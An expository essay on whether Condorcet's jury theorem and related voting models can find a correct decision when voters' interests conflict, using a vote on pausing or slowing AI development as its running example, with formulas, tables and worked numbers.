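# Shared Interests and Distributive Conflict in Decisions on Slowing AI

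## What does Condorcet's theorem assume about what voters want?

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about how often a majority vote picks the right one of two options. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. Under the theorem's conditions, a large crowd of mediocre judges is almost always right, so some political theorists treat it as an argument for democracy.

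Condorcet's theorem concerns voters who all want the same thing. Slowing AI here means any deliberate policy that delays the development or deployment of more capable AI, from a brief pause to a long ban. A vote on such a policy seems like a way to combine what many people know about its uncertain consequences. But the policy would also help some people and harm others, with different effects on workers, owners, firms, nations, the old, the young, and people not yet born. Whether the theorem is useful when voters want different things depends on an assumption that is easy to miss because it is not among the theorem's stated conditions.

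### The theorem

The modern version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, starts from two options, one of which is correct however the vote turns out. Every voter has the same probability *p* of voting for the correct option. This probability is the voter's competence, and it must exceed one half. The voters must also be independent, in the sense that one voter's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is correct is then

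$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum includes every *k* large enough to form a majority. As *n* grows, the sum rises towards 1. A coin weighted to land heads 55 percent of the time will often show tails on a single toss, but over a thousand tosses it will almost certainly show more heads than tails. The last column below gives the result for voters who are slightly worse than chance.

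| Voters | Majority correct, competence 0.55 | Majority correct, competence 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Real electorates do not meet these conditions. Voters read the same newspapers and trust the same experts, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Later versions of the theorem allow for much of this. In one by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, voters share evidence that sometimes misleads them. Majorities in larger electorates are still at least as reliable as those in smaller ones, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the shared evidence favors the correct option, plus half the probability that it favors neither. If everyone took their view of AI's dangers from the same few forecasts, and such forecasts misled people one time in five, a majority of any size would be right at most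 80 percent of the time. The theorem also extends to more than two options, which matters because AI could be slowed to many different degrees. Under plurality voting, each voter need only be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one.

### One correct option for the whole electorate

All of these repairs keep the same definition of a correct vote, which is a vote for the one option that is correct for all the voters together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conventional jury models implicitly assume that voters share the goal of a correct collective decision. If such voters had all the facts, their competence would rise to 1 and they would vote unanimously. Every split vote therefore comes from error, and in an electorate with competence 0.55, about 45 percent of the voters are wrong.

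This is the shared-interest assumption: all voters would favour the same option if they knew all the facts. The mathematics doesn't strictly require it. People with opposed interests could set them aside and all vote on some common question, and the calculation above would give the same result. But voters need some reason to vote on the same question, and a common interest is the most obvious one.

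A criminal jury comes close to the ideal of voters who all want the same outcome given the facts. The defendant either committed the crime or did not, and any juror who knew for certain that he did would vote to convict, because the law settles what follows from guilt and no juror stands to gain by the verdict. John Stuart Mill wanted elections to work like this. Hawthorne recounts in *Voting in Search of the Public Good* that Mill held a citizen's vote has no more to do with "personal wishes than the verdict of a juryman".

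Suppose that before a vote on a five-year pause in AI development, everyone learned exactly what the pause would do, including how far it would lower the chance of a catastrophe, whose jobs would last longer and which medicines would arrive late. A translator ten years from retirement might well favour the pause, while a patient waiting for one of the medicines might well oppose it, and neither would be mistaken. This is distributive conflict, in which fully informed people still favour different options because each option benefits different people.

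If the pause is better for the translator and worse for the patient, any vote that is correct by the standard of her interest is incorrect by the standard of his. An electorate with competence 0.55 by her standard therefore has competence 0.45 by his. According to the table, the same majority of 1,001 voters is right 99.9 percent of the time by her standard and almost never by his. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either standard. Hawthorne makes a related point more sympathetically, that the theorem holds for any coherent conception of the public good, provided voters have some skill at recognising it. The correctness standard, the test that makes an option the right one, has to come from outside the theorem.

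### Beliefs, interests and values

People who disagree about slowing AI may differ in what they believe about it, what they stand to gain or lose from it, or what they care about.

Hawthorne's example of a hard public question, national health insurance, is a disagreement about beliefs. Well-informed and well-meaning people on both sides think the policy they support would make nearly everyone better off. Two people who both want above all to avoid an AI catastrophe can disagree in the same way. One may expect a pause to give safety researchers more time, while the other expects it to let less careful developers catch up. At least one of them is wrong, and better information would show which. A large vote helps with disagreements like these because independent errors tend to cancel out.

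The translator and the patient agree about the facts, but their interests conflict. If they changed places, they would change votes. Counting the votes of more people like them measures how many there are of each and does not correct anyone's error.

People with the same information and the same amount to lose can also disagree because their values differ. One may think that people living two centuries from now matter as much as people living today, while the other puts the living first. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to this disagreement either, unless there is a fact about which of them is right. If there is, one of them is mistaken, and voting might correct the mistake.

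In practice the three are hard to separate, since people find it easy to believe what suits them, and the ballots look the same in each case. A result of 60 to 40 in favour of slowing AI could mean that 40 percent of voters misjudged the facts, or that they judged the facts correctly and stood to lose from slowing AI. Only in the first case is the size of the majority evidence about whether the minority should reconsider.

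### Rousseau's question

The difficulty predates the theorem. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the will of all, which is the sum of wills that each concern a private interest, from the general will, which concerns only the common interest. In a puzzling passage that *La distinction rousseauiste entre volonté de tous et volonté générale* reproduces, he added that the general will is what remains of the private wills after removing the pluses and minuses that cancel out.

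Rousseau held that a citizen voting on a law should give his opinion on whether it conforms to the general will, not on whether he likes it. In Rousseau's view, a citizen who ends up in the minority learns that he was mistaken about the general will.

In 1988 the political scientist Bernard Grofman and the sociologist Scott Feld pointed out how closely this matches Condorcet. Votes are opinions on a matter of fact, the fact does not depend on the vote, and the majority is probably right about it. They explained Rousseau's dislike of factions in the same terms: people who vote as a bloc amount to fewer independent voters, and fewer voters make a less reliable majority. The next year Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, argued the matter out, with objections from the philosophers David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron and a reply from Grofman and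 Feld. (If either thinker influenced the other, Estlund added, it was probably Rousseau, whose book appeared 23 years before Condorcet's.)

Estlund thought that Grofman and Feld had focused on the lesser of two problems with factions. In Rousseau's account, most citizens judge whether a measure is in the common interest of the whole society, while members of a faction judge whether it is in the common interest of the faction. When people answer different questions, Estlund wrote, "there is no pooling of wisdom", however many of them vote. The numbers in Grofman and Feld's reply support his view, perhaps more than they intended. If five of nine voters with competence 0.6 hold an internal vote and then all vote for the winning side, the group's reliability falls from 73 to 68 percent. With 101 voters at 0.55, a bare majority voting as a bloc lowers reliability by about 8 points. With 1,001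 voters, it lowers reliability by only about one point, because a bloc of 501 would be right nearly 99 percent of the time. In a national vote, blocs therefore do little harm if their members are still judging the common good, but the theorem does not apply if they are not.

More important for AI, Estlund also noticed that the common interest must depend in some way on individuals' interests, which can have nothing in common. In that case there is no general will to discover. He allowed that Rousseau could reply that people so divided do not form a political community in the first place, but he did not develop this reply.

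Waldron stressed the result in the right-hand column of the table, that a larger electorate is more reliably wrong if average competence is below one half. He argued that Rousseau had no great confidence that real voters would exceed that level. Waldron also denied that the general will is separate from self-interest. In his account, it aims at a good that serves each person's own interest, so a competent voter follows the interests he shares with everyone else, while an incompetent one follows the interests that set him against others. This brings selfish voting inside the theorem as a kind of incompetence, but it works only where voters share enough interests. The patient who votes against the pause is incompetent in this sense only if he shares an interest with the translator that outweighs his interest in the medicine.

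In their reply, Grofman and Feld conceded that a public interest does not exist in every choice, and they called it absurd to claim that interests never conflict. They said the search for a general will presupposes some common values as well as common interests. They also cited the political theorist Brian Barry's list of Rousseau's own conditions: civic virtue, a small state, rough economic equality among the citizens, and a matter that affects everyone. A vote on slowing AI would meet the last condition, but it would fail the condition of economic equality nearly everywhere.

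*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* raises the more radical objection that, for Rousseau, the majority's opinion makes the general will what it is, so there is no independent fact for voters to be right about. That reading is hard to reconcile with the passages, several of which Estlund and Waldron cite, where Rousseau allows that an assembly can get the general will wrong.

### Condorcet and Black

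Condorcet said less about opposed interests than one would hope. In the passages that Waldron quotes, he treats personal interest mainly as a source of knowledge. He thought pure democracy would suit only a people more enlightened than any in history, and that other popular assemblies should decide only questions of property, liberty and security, where each person's own stake is enough to inform his judgment. Personal stakes help voters judge in this way when their interests align. Property fits less well, since people who own none may see it differently. When voters do worse than chance, Condorcet blames prejudice, and he does not consider there that each voter might be correctly judging what is good for himself.

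Elsewhere, Condorcet described majority rule without appealing to truth. He wrote that people first adopted it for the sake of peace, not to avoid error. In his account, it placed authority where force already lay, and the smaller number gave way to the larger. This fits opposed interests, but it gives the losers no reason to think they were mistaken. For the theorem, as *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) explains, he instead posited an ideal standard that ranks the options from best to worst. He then asked how likely an assembly's decision is to be true by that standard.

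Duncan Black, the economist who revived interest in Condorcet's work in 1958, denied that elections have such a standard of correctness. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, suggest that where no choice is correct in itself, "correct" can mean whatever an infinitely large voting population would choose by majority. The mathematics still holds under this definition, but the theorem then shows only that a big sample resembles the population it comes from, not that the majority's choice is right for the patient.

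In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that whether voters report a taste or make a judgment depends largely on how the question is worded. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union invites them to report a taste, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" invites a judgment that could be false. The 2016 referendum asked what the UK "should" do, which could be read either way. A ballot on slowing AI would face the same choice of wording. Asking whether slowing AI is "better" would also raise the question of for whom, which the translator and the patient would answer differently.

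Black's denial is too sweeping if it covers all of politics, because a vote can be right when one option is better for every voter. His point is strongest where voters' interests conflict. Whether Condorcet's theorem applies here therefore depends on whether there is one correct answer on slowing AI or a different one for each group.

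## If everyone votes for their own interest, what does a majority find?

Suppose a ballot on the pause in AI development asked voters only whether the pause would be better for them personally. The translator should then vote for it and the patient against it, though either could misjudge their own interest. A version of Condorcet's theorem still holds in this case. A large vote can find the majority interest, which is the option that is better for more than half of the voters. But the conditions are stricter than Condorcet's, and a well-informed minority can defeat a larger group whose members are right more often than not.

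### One truth for each voter

The political scientist Nicholas Miller proposed a theorem of this kind in 1986, and the philosophers Christian List and Kai Spiekermann proposed another in 2016. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their idea, each voter tries to track a fact about herself, and the collective decision is correct if it is correct for most individuals. Under assumptions much like Condorcet's, larger majorities are also more reliable.

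The philosopher Alvin Goldman came to a similar view in 1999 while asking which social practices spread knowledge. *What Should the Voter Know* discusses his account, in which a voter mainly needs to know which option would turn out better from her own point of view. If every voter knows this, the majority is certain to get the outcome it prefers. List and Spiekermann connected Goldman's claim to Condorcet's theorem by giving each voter a separate correct answer to find.

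People can be wrong about their own interests, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out. A translator may know what she wants from the next ten years and still misjudge whether a pause would give it to her. If people could not make such mistakes, every majority would be correct by definition, and all of this would be trivial.

The majority interest also depends on who is voting. Slowing AI could be in the interest of most voters in a country but against the interest of most voters in the city where its AI companies have their offices. Adding voters can therefore change which option is in the majority interest, though it doesn't change which option is correct in Condorcet's sense.

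### When the larger side wins

Suppose that a share *m* of the electorate gains from slowing AI, and that each of these voters judges her own interest correctly with probability *p*. Everyone else loses from slowing AI and judges correctly with probability *q*. The votes for slowing come from people who gain from it and know it, and from people who lose from it and don't. If voters make their errors independently, slowing wins a large vote when

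$$mp+(1-m)(1-q)>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The same condition can be written as

$$m\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)>(1-m)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

In this form, each side's strength is its size multiplied by the amount by which its competence exceeds one half. If everyone gains from slowing, so that *m* is 1, the condition reduces to Condorcet's requirement that competence exceed one half. If the two sides are equally competent and better than chance, the larger side wins.

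If 60 percent of an electorate gains from slowing AI and both sides have competence 0.6, slowing gets 36 percent of all votes from people who gain and 16 percent from people who lose but vote against their own interest. The total is 52 percent, a majority narrow enough that the size of the electorate matters. With 1,001 voters, the majority interest would win about 90 percent of the time, and in a national vote it would almost always win.

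Now suppose that the people who gain have competence 0.55 and the people who lose have competence 0.9. Slowing gets 33 percent of the vote from the first group and 4 percent from the second, so it loses with 37 percent although it is better for 60 percent of the voters. Adding voters makes this wrong result more certain. To win against opponents this well informed, the majority would need competence of about 0.77.

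The count would be the same if every voter knew her own interest perfectly and only 37 percent gained from slowing AI. So unless there is some independent reason to think that the two sides understand their interests about equally well, a defeat for slowing is not evidence that most people would lose from it.

### Who knows their own interest better?

Some of the people who gain from fast AI are probably very well informed about it. An engineer at an AI company knows roughly what a five-year pause would do to her salary and shares. Much of what other people would gain from a pause is harder to see, because it consists of harms that would not happen, such as layoffs or accidents.

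But the engineer isn't typical of the people who gain from fast AI. Those people also include patients whose disease has no treatment yet and shoppers who would pay a little less for many things. Most of them have no special knowledge of AI. On the other side, a translator who has watched her rates fall may understand her position as well as the engineer does. The formula depends on the average competence of each side, and it isn't obvious which average is higher.

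A small informed group can still decide the result when everyone else is only slightly better than chance. Suppose again that 60 percent of voters gain from slowing AI, and that all voters have competence 0.55. Slowing wins with 51 percent. If competence rises to 0.95 among one tenth of the voters who lose from slowing, or 4 percent of the electorate, slowing's share falls to 49.4 percent and it loses. If an equally large group that gains from slowing, such as translators, became just as well informed, slowing would win again.

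### Pooling judgments and voting as a block

In *Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy*, Goodin and Spiekermann (2014) propose a strategy for a less informed majority, which they call epistemic solidarity. They imagine a society of Masses and Elites with opposed interests, in which the Masses are more numerous but the Elites understand their own interests better than the Masses understand theirs. Before the election, the Masses hold a ballot among themselves, in which each member votes sincerely for the option she thinks is in the Masses' interest. In the election, they all vote for the option that won that ballot. (The article appeared in a journal in 2015, and their 2018 book *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* has a chapter on the subject.)

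Condorcet's theorem applies to the first step because the members of the group share an interest. The second step stops members who misjudged their interest from voting for the other side.

One of their examples has 100 Masses with competence 0.51 and 21 Elites with competence 0.7. If everyone votes separately, the Masses' interest wins 28 percent of the time. If the Masses pool their judgments first, it wins 58 percent of the time. Raising the Masses' competence to 0.55 increases these figures to 56 and 84 percent.

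In Grofman and Feld's calculations, all the voters were looking for the same answer, so blocs made a majority less reliable by discarding independent judgments that would have helped everyone. Here the Elites' judgments concern a different question, so the Masses lose nothing by leaving those judgments out.

The Elites can pool too, and Goodin and Spiekermann think they may find it easier because they have better networks. If only the Elites pool in the example with competence 0.55, the Masses' chance of winning falls from 56 to 16 percent. Pooling by one side can also reverse the result in both cases about slowing AI. The table gives the share of the vote for slowing when 60 percent of a large electorate gain from it, assuming any group that pools finds its true interest.

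| Who pools | Both sides have competence 0.6 | Majority 0.55, minority 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52% | 37% |
| Only those who gain from slowing | 76% | 64% |
| Only those who lose from slowing | 36% | 33% |
| Both sides | 60% | 60% |

When both sides pool their information, everyone votes as if fully informed and the larger side wins. When only the minority pools, slowing AI loses even in the case where it would have won if neither side had pooled. An unorganised majority would need competence above 0.83 to beat a united minority of 40 percent.

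The Masses don't all have to pool. In a society with five times as many Masses as Elites, and competences of 0.51 and 0.7 respectively, Goodin and Spiekermann calculate that the Masses' interest wins in a large electorate if a little over 6 percent of the Masses pool and none of the Elites do. If 80 percent of the Elites pool, about 16 percent of the Masses are still enough. They conclude that Masses who practise epistemic solidarity will almost always win.

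That conclusion depends a lot on the small size of their Elites. By the same formula, when 60 percent gain from slowing AI and the competences are 0.55 and 0.9, about 48 percent of those who gain would have to pool before slowing could win. If the whole minority pooled as well, the figure would be 63 percent. Few political organisations enrol half of the people whose interests they serve, let alone persuade them all to vote the same way.

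### What can go wrong with pooling

Pooling helps only a group whose members are right more often than wrong and whose errors are not all the same. If an advertising campaign convinced most translators that a pause would eliminate their jobs, when it would in fact protect them, a ballot among translators would go against the pause. Those who had seen through the campaign would then also vote against the pause, and against their own interest, out of solidarity. The method also depends on sincere voting in the first ballot. Goodin and Spiekermann expect social pressure to secure this, since a single vote in a large group is very unlikely to change the result.

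People also have to know who shares their interest. In his later *Epistemic network injustice*, Spiekermann warns that consulting others about one's interests works only if they share one's fundamental interests. Goodin and Spiekermann studied the problem with computer simulations in which each person guesses which group she belongs to, joins it, and then votes as it decides. The Masses usually do better when people guess well and the Masses decide together how to vote.

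The exception occurs when only the Elites pool and the competences are 0.6 and 0.8. The Masses then do worst if people identify their own group correctly about 85 percent of the time, and slightly better if everyone always does. At 85 percent, around 15 of the 100 Masses join the Elites by mistake. They are too few to win the Elites' internal ballot, so they add votes to the side that harms them. A salaried worker could make this mistake in a vote on slowing AI if she thinks of herself mainly as an investor because her pension fund holds shares in AI companies.

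The Elites gain further if they are better at recognising each other. In another simulation, the Masses identify their own group only 60 percent of the time, while the Elites' accuracy varies. As the Elites' accuracy approaches 95 percent, the Masses' chance of winning falls to nearly one half, even though both groups pool and the Masses are almost five times as numerous. Goodin and Spiekermann consider 95 percent unrealistic.

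People who would gain from slowing AI can't knowingly organise as a group unless they already know that they would gain. It makes more sense to pool judgments among people who can recognise each other by something else, such as being translators or having a particular disease, whether or not they know what a pause would do for them. Such groups don't need to be very large. A thousand translators would be enough if their judgments were independent and slightly better than chance. Independence is probably the harder condition to meet, since members of a union or a patients' association tend to learn about AI from the same newsletter.

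### How much each person gains or loses

A more basic objection is that even a vote that always found the majority interest would reflect only how many people gain or lose, not how much. Suppose a pause would bring 60 percent of people a gain of $1,000 each and cost the other 40 percent $5,000 each. For every hundred people, gains would total $60,000 and losses $200,000, yet the pause would be in the majority interest, and perfectly informed voters would adopt it.

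With different numbers, the objection supports slowing AI. Fast AI might make services slightly cheaper for most people while ending the careers of a large minority. In both examples, better information would make the problem worse, because only the errors of careless voters might stop the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection against the theorems of Miller and of List and Spiekermann. In reply, it suggests an additive standard, by which the correct option is the one with the highest total value when everyone's gains and losses are added up. This standard takes the size of people's interests into account, though whether adding them up is the right way to weigh them is a separate moral question.

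In *Statistical utilitarianism* (2013; book chapter 2016), the mathematician Marcus Pivato proved that a large population can meet this standard even with poor information. His theorem concerns a planner who wants to choose the option with the highest average welfare. Each voter rates how good each option would be for her with a number. These ratings contain errors, because people misjudge what will happen to them and how they will feel about it. The planner also doesn't know exactly how to compare different people's ratings, since a 7 from one person may express more welfare than a 7 from another.

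The planner simply averages the reports for each option and picks the highest. The theorem gives a number of voters that is enough to make this work:

$$n\geq\frac{8\,(B^2v_c+v_e)}{f\,d^2}$$

Here *d* is the shortfall in average welfare that the planner will tolerate, and *f* is the acceptable probability of exceeding it. The variance of the errors in the reports is *v*<sub>e</sub>, while *v*<sub>c</sub> reflects the uncertainty about comparing people, and *B* is a limit on how large the welfare numbers typically are. In Pivato's example, welfare runs from −9 to 9, and with an electorate of 600,000 there is a 99 percent probability that average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most 1.1 percent of that range. As in Condorcet's reasoning, independent errors cancel out when there are enough of them, which here leaves an estimate of total welfare.

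The theorem requires much more information from voters than a tick on a ballot. Someone who gains a little from a pause must report a different number from someone who loses a great deal, and the numbers must mean roughly the same thing, on average, in each group. Some translators can use a more generous scale than others without affecting the result. But if translators as a group reported twice as much harm as patients for the same loss of welfare, a larger electorate would not correct the difference.

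The errors must also average out to zero. Pivato himself cites evidence that people's beliefs about their own happiness are systematically biased, which is hard to reconcile with this assumption. A bias that affects every option equally would cancel out when the planner compares them, but a bias about AI would not. If people generally overestimate how much a pause would benefit them, the average reported effect could be positive when the actual average is negative, however many people report.

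Voters may also be tempted to exaggerate. A patient who rates the pause at −2 has reason to write −9 if he knows that the planner will average the answers. Pivato acknowledges that his main theorem does little to address this. In his conclusion, he suggests a remedy from game theory called virtual implementation, which uses rules that make the intended option win with probability close to one rather than with certainty.

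A simpler partial remedy is to rescale each voter's scores so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1. But with only two options, this removes all information about how much each voter cares. The translator gives the pause 1 and the patient gives it 0, however strongly either of them feels, so adding up the scores is the same as counting votes. With more options, honest voters could express degrees of preference, such as 0.9 for a short pause and 0.2 for a long ban, but strategic voters would do best to give every option either 0 or 1.

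An ordinary majority vote can sometimes meet the additive standard even though voters report no numbers. With two options, each person has a gain from choosing one over the other, which is negative if they lose. Pivato shows that the majority picks the option with the higher total exactly when the median and the mean of these gains have the same sign. In the example of the $1,000 gains and $5,000 losses, the median is a gain of $1,000 but the mean is a loss of $1,400, so the majority picks the option with the lower total.

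The median and the mean agree if the stakes are spread evenly around their average, as in a bell curve. They also agree if the average gain is larger than the standard deviation, so that one option is clearly better for people in general. Neither condition seems safe to assume for slowing AI. If AI were paused, founders of AI companies could lose fortunes and some patients could die, while many other people might barely notice. With stakes this uneven, we would need to know how much people stand to gain or lose, not only how they vote, to tell whether the majority had chosen the option with the higher total.

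## Does voting still pool information when interests conflict?

Suppose nobody is sure how dangerous fast AI is, and each voter has seen a little evidence that the others have not. Ideally, a vote would combine this evidence as well as count how many people judge each option to be in their interest. Political economists say that voting aggregates information if a large electorate makes the same choice it would have made had everyone known the facts.

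Voting can still pool information when voters' interests differ, if the same news moves most of them in the same direction. It can fail when good news for one group is bad news for another, and sometimes when voters merely suspect that it is.

### Voting as if the others were tied

A single vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, in which case economists call it pivotal. A voter who cares only about the result should therefore choose the option that would be best if the other votes were tied, however unlikely that is. This can lead her to vote against her own evidence.

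*Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) gives the example of three jurors who must agree unanimously to convict. Guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, each juror has private evidence that is correct 80 percent of the time, and each wants to convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 70 percent. Suppose one juror has evidence of innocence and the other two follow their own evidence. Her vote matters only when both of them vote to convict. In that case, two of the three pieces of evidence point to guilt, so the probability of guilt is 80 percent and she should vote to convict as well. Under majority rule she would have no reason to do so, because her vote would matter only when the other two pieces of evidence conflicted.

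Hardly anyone reasons like this explicitly, and ties almost never happen in national votes. Still, *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) found that voters in its experiments adjusted their behaviour in the direction this reasoning predicts, though not all the way. Economists who model these votes look for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which no voter could do better by voting differently.

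### When news moves everyone the same way

In *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997) proved that large elections can aggregate information even when voters' preferences differ. In a vote on slowing AI, these voters would differ in how much danger they accept. The translator might want a pause at a slight risk of catastrophe and the patient only at a serious one, but evidence of danger would make both more inclined to support slowing.

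As the electorate grows, the share of voters whose vote depends on their private evidence falls towards zero. Most people favor one side so strongly that no single piece of evidence would change their minds. The election still produces the same result as if every voter had full information. If only one percent of ten million voters respond to their evidence, that is still 100,000 people, which is enough for their errors to cancel out.

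It also matters that these voters are the right ones to decide the result, and Bhattacharya's *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections* (2021) explains how this can happen when voters consider the case where their vote breaks a tie. Suppose fast AI is either dangerous or safe, and an informed majority would want to slow it only if it is dangerous. At first, slowing would get 49 percent of the vote if AI is dangerous and 45 percent if it is safe, so it would lose either way. A tie is much more likely if AI is dangerous, so a voter who imagines breaking one should assume AI is dangerous. More people therefore vote for slowing, and its share rises until a tie is about equally likely in both cases, for example at 52 percent if AI is dangerous and 48 percent if it is safe. Slowing then wins only if AI is dangerous, as an informed majority would want.

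A narrow result can therefore still reflect a well-informed choice. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium, an option's vote share is very close to the share it needs to win, whatever that threshold is.

Their result generally fails if voters are unsure how preferences are distributed. A tie might then mean only that more people than expected resemble the patient, so a voter could infer less from it about the danger. This is a serious limitation for AI, since few people could say how many of their fellow citizens would accept a given risk in return for faster progress.

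### When the same news divides voters

Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe would probably make most people more favourable to slowing it, but evidence about whose jobs AI will replace could move voters in opposite directions. *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2013) gives a condition that separates the two cases. Elections aggregate information if, for any change in voters' beliefs, a randomly chosen voter is always more likely to switch towards one particular option than away from it. If this condition fails, there are equilibria in which a large electorate very probably makes a choice that it would not have made with full information.

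Suppose fast AI will benefit either only office workers, by making them more productive, or only manual workers, by making office work cheaper. Office workers are 60 percent of the electorate, and a pause would leave both groups roughly as they are. If everyone knew who would gain, a majority would vote for fast AI only if it benefits office workers. But any evidence that makes one group favour fast AI turns the other against it.

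Bhattacharya (2021) finds three equilibria in votes of this kind. In one, the vote pools voters' information. In another, which he calls block voting, almost all manual workers vote for fast AI and all office workers vote for the pause. Fast AI gets about 40 percent of the vote and loses, even if it would have benefited the other 60 percent.

A few manual workers still follow their own evidence, so fast AI gets slightly more votes when it benefits manual workers. This makes a tie, though still extremely unlikely, more likely in that case. An office worker who imagines breaking a tie therefore concludes that fast AI would benefit manual workers, and votes against it.

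In the third equilibrium, only the people in each group with the most at stake vote for fast AI, and only if their own evidence favours it. Everyone else votes for a pause, the more familiar option, and the pause again wins whether or not most people would gain from it. The model doesn't determine which of the three equilibria voters will reach.

Bhattacharya sees a bias towards the familiar in referendum results. By March 2021, Australians had passed 8 of 44 proposed constitutional amendments, and between 1904 and 2019 Americans passed about 41 percent of statewide ballot initiatives. These figures are weak evidence for the theory, because voters may have fully understood most of the proposals they rejected.

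*The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey 2005; journal version 2007) finds a related failure when voters can abstain. One of its numerical examples fits the two groups of workers if we add voters with fixed views. In this version, 35 percent of voters are office workers, 34 percent are manual workers, 30 percent always favour slowing AI and 1 percent always oppose it. One voter in ten knows which group fast AI would benefit. If it would benefit office workers, slowing would be better for 64 percent of voters, yet in one equilibrium fast AI wins with 50.07 percent of the votes cast.

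Most uninformed office workers abstain in this equilibrium. They know that informed office workers slightly outnumber informed manual workers, so they prefer to leave the decision to people who know more and share their interest. The uninformed manual workers all vote for fast AI, although in this case it would harm them. By Kim and Fey's formula, the problem disappears if at least 15 percent of voters, rather than 10 percent, are informed. With other numbers, an option can win against the interest of almost two thirds of the electorate.

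### When voters agree only at the extremes

People's interests in the pace of AI might conflict at some levels of danger and not at others. If fast AI were very likely to cause a catastrophe, the patient would want to slow it too, since a new medicine would not help him much. If fast AI were perfectly safe, even the translator might prefer cheaper services and better medicine to a few more years of work. The two would disagree at levels of danger between these extremes.

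Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, analyses a vote with this structure. Odora's own example is an election between candidates who differ in quality and ideology, so the application to AI here is only an illustration. Let *θ* be the danger of fast AI on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Each voter is equally likely to resemble the translator or the patient, and their benefits from slowing AI are

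$$u_{\text{translator}}=\theta-\pi,\qquad u_{\text{patient}}=\theta-(1-\pi)$$

where *π* is a number below one half. If *π* is 0.3, both lose from slowing when the danger is below 0.3, and both gain when it is above 0.7. In between, the translator gains and the patient loses. The probability of disagreement is 1 − 2*π*, or 40 percent.

Voters don't observe the danger, *θ*, directly. Each sees one sign, which is worrying with probability *θ* and otherwise reassuring. When *θ* is 0.95, about 95 percent of a large electorate sees a worrying sign. If everyone voted according to their sign, slowing would win easily at that level of danger and lose easily when the danger is very low.

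But voters have reason not to follow their own signs. A vote changes the result only if the others tie. If the others all follow their signs, a tie means they saw equal numbers of worrying and reassuring ones, which suggests a danger of about 0.5. With 101 voters, the patient's own worrying sign would raise his estimate only to about 0.505. He favours slowing only above 0.7, so he ignores the sign.

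Now suppose everyone ignores the signs, and people like the translator vote for slowing while people like the patient vote against it. Voters then learn nothing about the danger from a tie, so each has only her own sign to go on. A worrying sign raises the patient's estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, which is below 0.7, so he still votes against slowing. A reassuring sign lowers the translator's estimate to 0.33, which is above 0.3, so she still votes for it. Since neither has a reason to change, this is an equilibrium. The result depends only on which type has more voters. Even at a danger of 0.95, when every voter would gain from slowing AI, slowing wins only half the time.

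The same calculation works whenever the patient's threshold is at least two thirds, which makes the probability of disagreement at least one third. Odora proves that voting by type is the only symmetric equilibrium in these cases. An equilibrium is symmetric if all voters use the same strategy and both types are equally willing to follow a sign that goes against their leaning. So no symmetric equilibrium reliably finds the right option, even where everyone would agree on it.

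If disagreement is less likely than that, some voters follow signs that go against their leaning, but their share falls towards zero as the electorate grows. Odora does not prove that the vote fails in this range. As in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result, a tiny share of a huge electorate might still be enough for the vote to succeed.

Unlike block voting, this failure can occur without anyone thinking about ties, because a patient who considered only his own worrying sign would also find it insufficient. The failure arises because each voter knows so little. If each voter saw three independent signs, three worrying ones would raise a patient's estimate to 0.8, and voting by type alone would be an equilibrium only if the probability of disagreement were at least 60 percent.

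The result is puzzling at first, because worrying news makes both types more favourable to slowing. But Bhattacharya's condition, as stated in 2013, requires any change in belief to make some voters switch. Here a small change makes nobody switch, because neither type is close to undecided, although Odora describes their preferences as meeting the condition. A real electorate contains many people between the translator and the patient, and one sign would be enough to sway some of them. The model also excludes abstention and discussion before the vote, and Odora leaves open whether discussion would help. The model gives stronger support to the claim that agreement in extreme cases does not guarantee a good vote than to the claim that one third is a critical number for AI.

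### When nobody knows who will win

In all these models, the electorate as a whole has the relevant information, but the outcome may not reflect it. Sometimes the information does not exist yet. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed that a majority can then reject a policy that would benefit a majority, even if every voter is rational and indifferent to risk.

Their subject was trade liberalisation, but the argument carries over to AI. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters know that they will gain 1 from fast AI. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but nobody can tell which of them will be which. Each of these 60 voters has a one-third chance of gaining 1 and a two-thirds chance of losing 1, so she expects to lose one third:

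$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1-\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1=-\tfrac{1}{3}$$

All 60 uncertain voters vote against fast AI, and it loses by 60 to 40, even though 60 people would have gained from it and total gains would have exceeded total losses by 20. The result would be the same even if everyone knew these figures before voting, because the 20 uncertain voters who would gain don't know they are among the winners.

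Uncertainty can also lead people to vote for a policy that most of them will regret. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, a reform benefits only 30 percent of the population. Ten percent know that they will gain, and the rest face a small chance of a large gain and a large chance of a small loss. The expected gain for this second group is positive, so the reform passes unanimously, but it leaves 70 percent worse off.

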